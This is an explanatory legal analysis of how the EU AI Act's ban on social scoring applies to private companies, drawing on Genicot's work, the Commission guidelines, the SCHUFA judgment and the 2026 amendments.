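Genicot finds that the legislators debated social scoring little compared with practices such as real-time biometric identification, and the drafting history is consistent with this. He credits the data protection bodies with suggesting the extension and the Council with endorsing it in the general approach. eucrim's *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* also presents the extension as a decision made in the general approach. Neither account mentions the Slovenian text, which had added private actors to the Council's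 draft a year earlier. The data protection bodies asked for the change before the EESC, Slovakia or Austria did, but there is no direct evidence that Slovenia acted because of them.

Genicot also calls the extension the only major amendment to the Commission's ban, but by his own analysis, Slovenia's deletion of "trustworthiness" from the definition should count as a second. He argues that the final definition covers practically any AI score of an individual, and that the legislators presumably had in mind only scores of someone's "morality", "integrity" or "trustworthiness". The definition became that broad largely because of Slovenia's deletion.

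## What does the ban now forbid a private company to do?

Nearly any AI score of a person fits the final definition, so whether a company may use one depends mostly on what data goes into it and what happens to the person afterwards. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the most detailed explanation of which uses are forbidden. They appeared on 4 February 2025, two days after the ban took effect. The guidelines are not binding, and the courts may read the ban differently, but member states must take them into account when they enforce the Act.

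### What counts as a score

The ban applies to providers, which develop or sell AI systems, and to deployers, which use them. The Commission accepts a number, a ranking or a label as a score. Classification does not require any judgement of the person, so sorting people by age or sex could count. A rating of a company is normally outside the ban, but one that adds up the behaviour of all its employees may be covered if it directly affects them. Passengers' star ratings of a driver are also outside the ban, unless the platform combines them with other information and has an AI system analyse the result.

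The Commission sets no minimum length for "a certain period of time", but it explains that the data must span a period and that a one-time rating using data from a very specific context should not count. The span of the data therefore matters more than how often the company scores someone. A bank that scores an applicant once, using five years of transactions, could well meet the condition.

The data condition excludes even less. Social behaviour includes paying debts and using services, and personal characteristics include income, address, profession and type of car. The condition covers this data whether the company collected it, bought it or inferred it from something else.

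### Who caused the treatment?

The score must lead to the worse treatment, but it need not be the only cause. If staff combine the score with their own assessment, the ban can still apply as long as the AI's output plays "a sufficiently important role". A lender presumably could not avoid the ban by having an employee approve each rejection if the employee almost always follows the score. Because the Act also bans the sale of such systems, the Commission considers it enough that a system is intended to produce the worse treatment or capable of it, even if nobody has suffered it yet.

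The ban can also apply when one organisation makes the score and another acts on it. In the Commission's example, a public authority obtains a creditworthiness score from a private company, which built it from information about people's behaviour drawn from various sources. This is very close to the gap Slovakia pointed out in 2021.

To support this reading, the Commission cites a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. SCHUFA is a private company that sells lenders scores predicting whether people will repay. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the bureau what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score, which was 85.96 per cent according to Genicot, and outlined its method. It refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets,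 and said its clients made the actual decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), delivered on 7 December, rejected that division of labour. The judges held that calculating a score can itself be a decision under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts solely automated decisions, if the client "draws strongly" on the score. The German court had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases where the score is too low.

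The judges were also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, because it had decided nothing. The bank could not explain it either, because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. The judgment made such scores unlawful unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies, so it did not ban credit scoring outright. It left the German court to check whether national law provided an exception.

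The case concerned data protection law, and the judges ruled before the AI Act was adopted. The Commission uses it to argue that credit scoring can count as an evaluation of people, and that a score can lead to treatment by someone other than its maker. The second point is a good analogy, because a scoring company and its client could otherwise each blame the other under the AI Act too. Article 5(1)(c) also applies more easily in one respect, since it does not require the decision to be solely automated. The analogy is weaker where a client treats the score as one factor among many, and Genicot thinks the score should play a decisive role before the ban applies.

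The Commission writes in its guidelines that the ban applies regardless of who provides or uses "the AI system or the score". That would cover both the second-hand marketplace that rated the tenant and the landlord who rejected her because of the rating. But Article 5(1)(c) mentions only the use of AI systems, so it still matters whether the landlord is using one, which is unclear.

### The two harm conditions

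Singling someone out for extra checks because of their score is unfavourable treatment, even if it causes no damage. Rewarding people with high scores can also count, because everyone else is then treated less favourably. Detrimental treatment, by contrast, requires some harm.

For the unrelated-context condition, the Commission asks whether the data has an "apparent connection" to the purpose of the evaluation. This differs slightly from the article, which compares the context the data came from with the context where the person is treated worse. The Commission's test is closer to the one Catelijne Muller of the EESC proposed in 2021, which depended on whether the information was reasonably relevant.

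The Commission says the ban does not cover profiling users for safety reasons if the data is relevant to that purpose and the consequences are not disproportionate to the misbehaviour. This can help companies such as Match Group, the dating company, which bans people for behaviour in other contexts. A record of violence elsewhere is clearly relevant to safety on a date, even though the contexts differ.

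To judge whether treatment is disproportionate, the Commission weighs how badly it affects the person against how serious the behaviour was. The Commission also calls for attention to fairness and social justice, which gives companies little certainty. Treatment may be unjustified simply because it has no legitimate aim.

This condition is hard to apply to AI scoring. Genicot notes that "gravity" makes sense for misconduct, which a person can be held responsible for, but developers choose variables because they predict something. Some lenders, for example, look at how long an applicant spent reading the terms and conditions. It is hard to say how grave it is to read them quickly, or what interest rate would be proportionate.

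### Where the line falls for companies

The guidelines contain these examples of scoring by companies:

| Practice | Result | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| A life insurer has AI analyse spending data from a bank, then refuses customers or raises their premiums | Banned | The spending data is unrelated to eligibility for life insurance |
| A credit agency uses AI to decide who should get a housing loan, based on unrelated personal characteristics | Banned | The characteristics are unrelated to creditworthiness |
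| A lender scores customers on income, expenses and other financial circumstances | Allowed | The data is relevant and the lender follows consumer protection law |
| A car insurer charges a driver more after a device in the car records speeding | Allowed | The data shows a higher risk of accidents and the increase is proportionate |
| A company checks customers for fraud using their transactions | Allowed | The data is relevant to fraud and the consequences are proportionate |
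| An online shop offers faster returns to loyal customers who send little back | Allowed | Other customers keep the standard returns process |

The permitted practices would no longer be permitted if the deciding fact changed. If the car insurer based its premiums on drivers' social media posts, it would risk meeting the unrelated-context condition. If it used only the driving data but tripled the premium after one minor case of speeding, it could meet the disproportion condition instead.

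The ban's limits are clearest in consumer credit, where the lawful-evaluation sentence is less circular because another EU law specifies what data lenders may use. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 requires lenders to assess people on relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and forbids them to obtain this information from social networks. A bank that marked down applicants because their online friends had defaulted would therefore find it very hard to defend itself under the lawful-evaluation sentence.

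The life insurance example gives companies less help, because the Commission assumes that the spending data is unrelated. An insurer could reply that regular spending on cigarettes predicts an early death, and the guidelines do not settle whether that would be enough. In the housing loan example, the Commission does not name the unrelated characteristics.

The Commission considers it prohibited for a welfare agency to estimate fraud risk from a spouse's nationality, behaviour on social platforms or performance at work, when these have no apparent connection to fraud. A payment company that used the same kinds of data to block customers would face the same objection. It could still use past transactions and other data that is objectively relevant to fraud.

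All these cases raise the question of whether a statistical correlation is enough to make data related. Genicot describes newer credit scores that use the time of day when someone applies for a loan, or their activity on social networks, and quotes the slogan "all data is credit data". He expects a bank to argue that its model predicts defaults accurately and that any odd variable is only one of many. If that argument succeeded, the unrelated-context condition would have almost no effect on AI scoring, since developers select data because it predicts the outcome. The Commission's phrase "apparent connection" suggests that a company needs some reason beyond the correlation, but the guidelines do not explain how strong that reason must be.

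The company must supply that reason. According to the Commission, the provider and deployer must each show that the practice is legitimate when an authority checks a scoring system. They must disclose the types and sources of data and show that the resulting treatment is proportionate. A firm that bought a score without learning what went into it would struggle to do this.

### How much ordinary scoring does the ban reach?

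Genicot describes, and disputes, the view that the ban changes little for European companies. The Act expressly allows credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk uses, and politicians presented social scoring as something that happens in China. On this view, the ban is a safeguard in case an authoritarian government tries to introduce a similar system in Europe.

The guidelines partly support this. The Commission calls credit scoring, risk scoring and underwriting essential to financial and insurance businesses, and says they are not prohibited in themselves. Only two of its examples of banned social scoring involve companies scoring for their own business, and the rest involve public bodies. The Commission also notes that using data from unrelated contexts breaks data protection law in most cases. So for many companies, the ban may add a new penalty for something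 that was already illegal.

Genicot replies that a score becomes prohibited through its use, whatever its maker intended. He points to credit scores in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Credit bureaus designed them for lenders, but landlords began using them to choose tenants, employers to choose staff and car insurers to set premiums. The sociologist Akos Rona-Tas calls this the "off-label" use of scores. Genicot argues that if a company in the EU did the same with an AI-based credit score, it could be engaged in social scoring, even though the same score was lawful when a bank used it.

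This argument fits the text of Article 5(1)(c) well, at least for employers. A missed credit card payment has little to do with whether someone would be a good nurse. It is weaker for landlords, who can say that unpaid debts are relevant to whether a tenant will pay the rent.

The argument's implications for the credit bureau are less clear. If the bureau sold a score to a bank and an employer later got hold of it, punishing the bureau would seem harsh. Yet the Commission says a system need only be "capable of" producing the banned treatment. Taken literally, that could cover every credit score, because someone could misuse any of them. The Commission also writes that providers and deployers are liable only "within their respective responsibilities", so a court would probably consider whether the bureau knew about the misuse or could have prevented it.

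Genicot also compares the ban with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation. The ban is narrower because it covers only AI and only treatment that meets one of the harm conditions. But it has none of Article 22's exceptions, so an insurer could not avoid the ban by getting customers to consent to the use of unrelated spending data.

The guidelines agree with Genicot on several points, including that one organisation can make a score and another use it. Their agreement is not fully independent, because he shared a draft of his article with the Commission's team in August 2024 and reports that the guidelines reproduce some of its statements. In *EU AI Act unpacked 24*, the law firm Freshfields called the Commission's interpretation of the bans "notably broad" and advised companies to check that their systems do not fall under them.

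Genicot has the better reading of the law, but he acknowledges that the result depends on whether the courts will accept it.

### Fines, enforcement and the 2026 amendments

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the provisions on supervision and enforcement have applied since 2 August 2025. A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. The percentage therefore sets the maximum fine for companies with a turnover above 500 million euros.

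National authorities do most of the enforcement, in a system that the Future of Privacy Forum calls highly fragmented. When the Forum analysed the social-scoring ban in 2026, it knew of no enforcement or regulatory action under the ban. National guidance may not settle the hard cases either. *Prohibited practices*, a web page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, refers to the Commission's guidelines and stresses that each case needs its own assessment.

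The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left the social-scoring ban in Article 5(1)(c) unchanged. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans to Article 5, one on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and one on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026.

Other amendments matter more to companies that score people. Legislators postponed the high-risk requirements for uses such as credit scoring and insurance pricing until 2 December 2027. Until then, a lender's AI system is subject to the social-scoring ban but not to the high-risk duties. A private lender that puts its system into service before that date will have to meet those duties only if it later changes the design significantly, whereas the ban applies to older systems even if their design never changes.

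The amendments also gave the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, exclusive power over AI systems that form part of very large online platforms. If such a platform built an AI system to score its own users, the AI Office, rather than a national authority, would investigate and could impose the fine.
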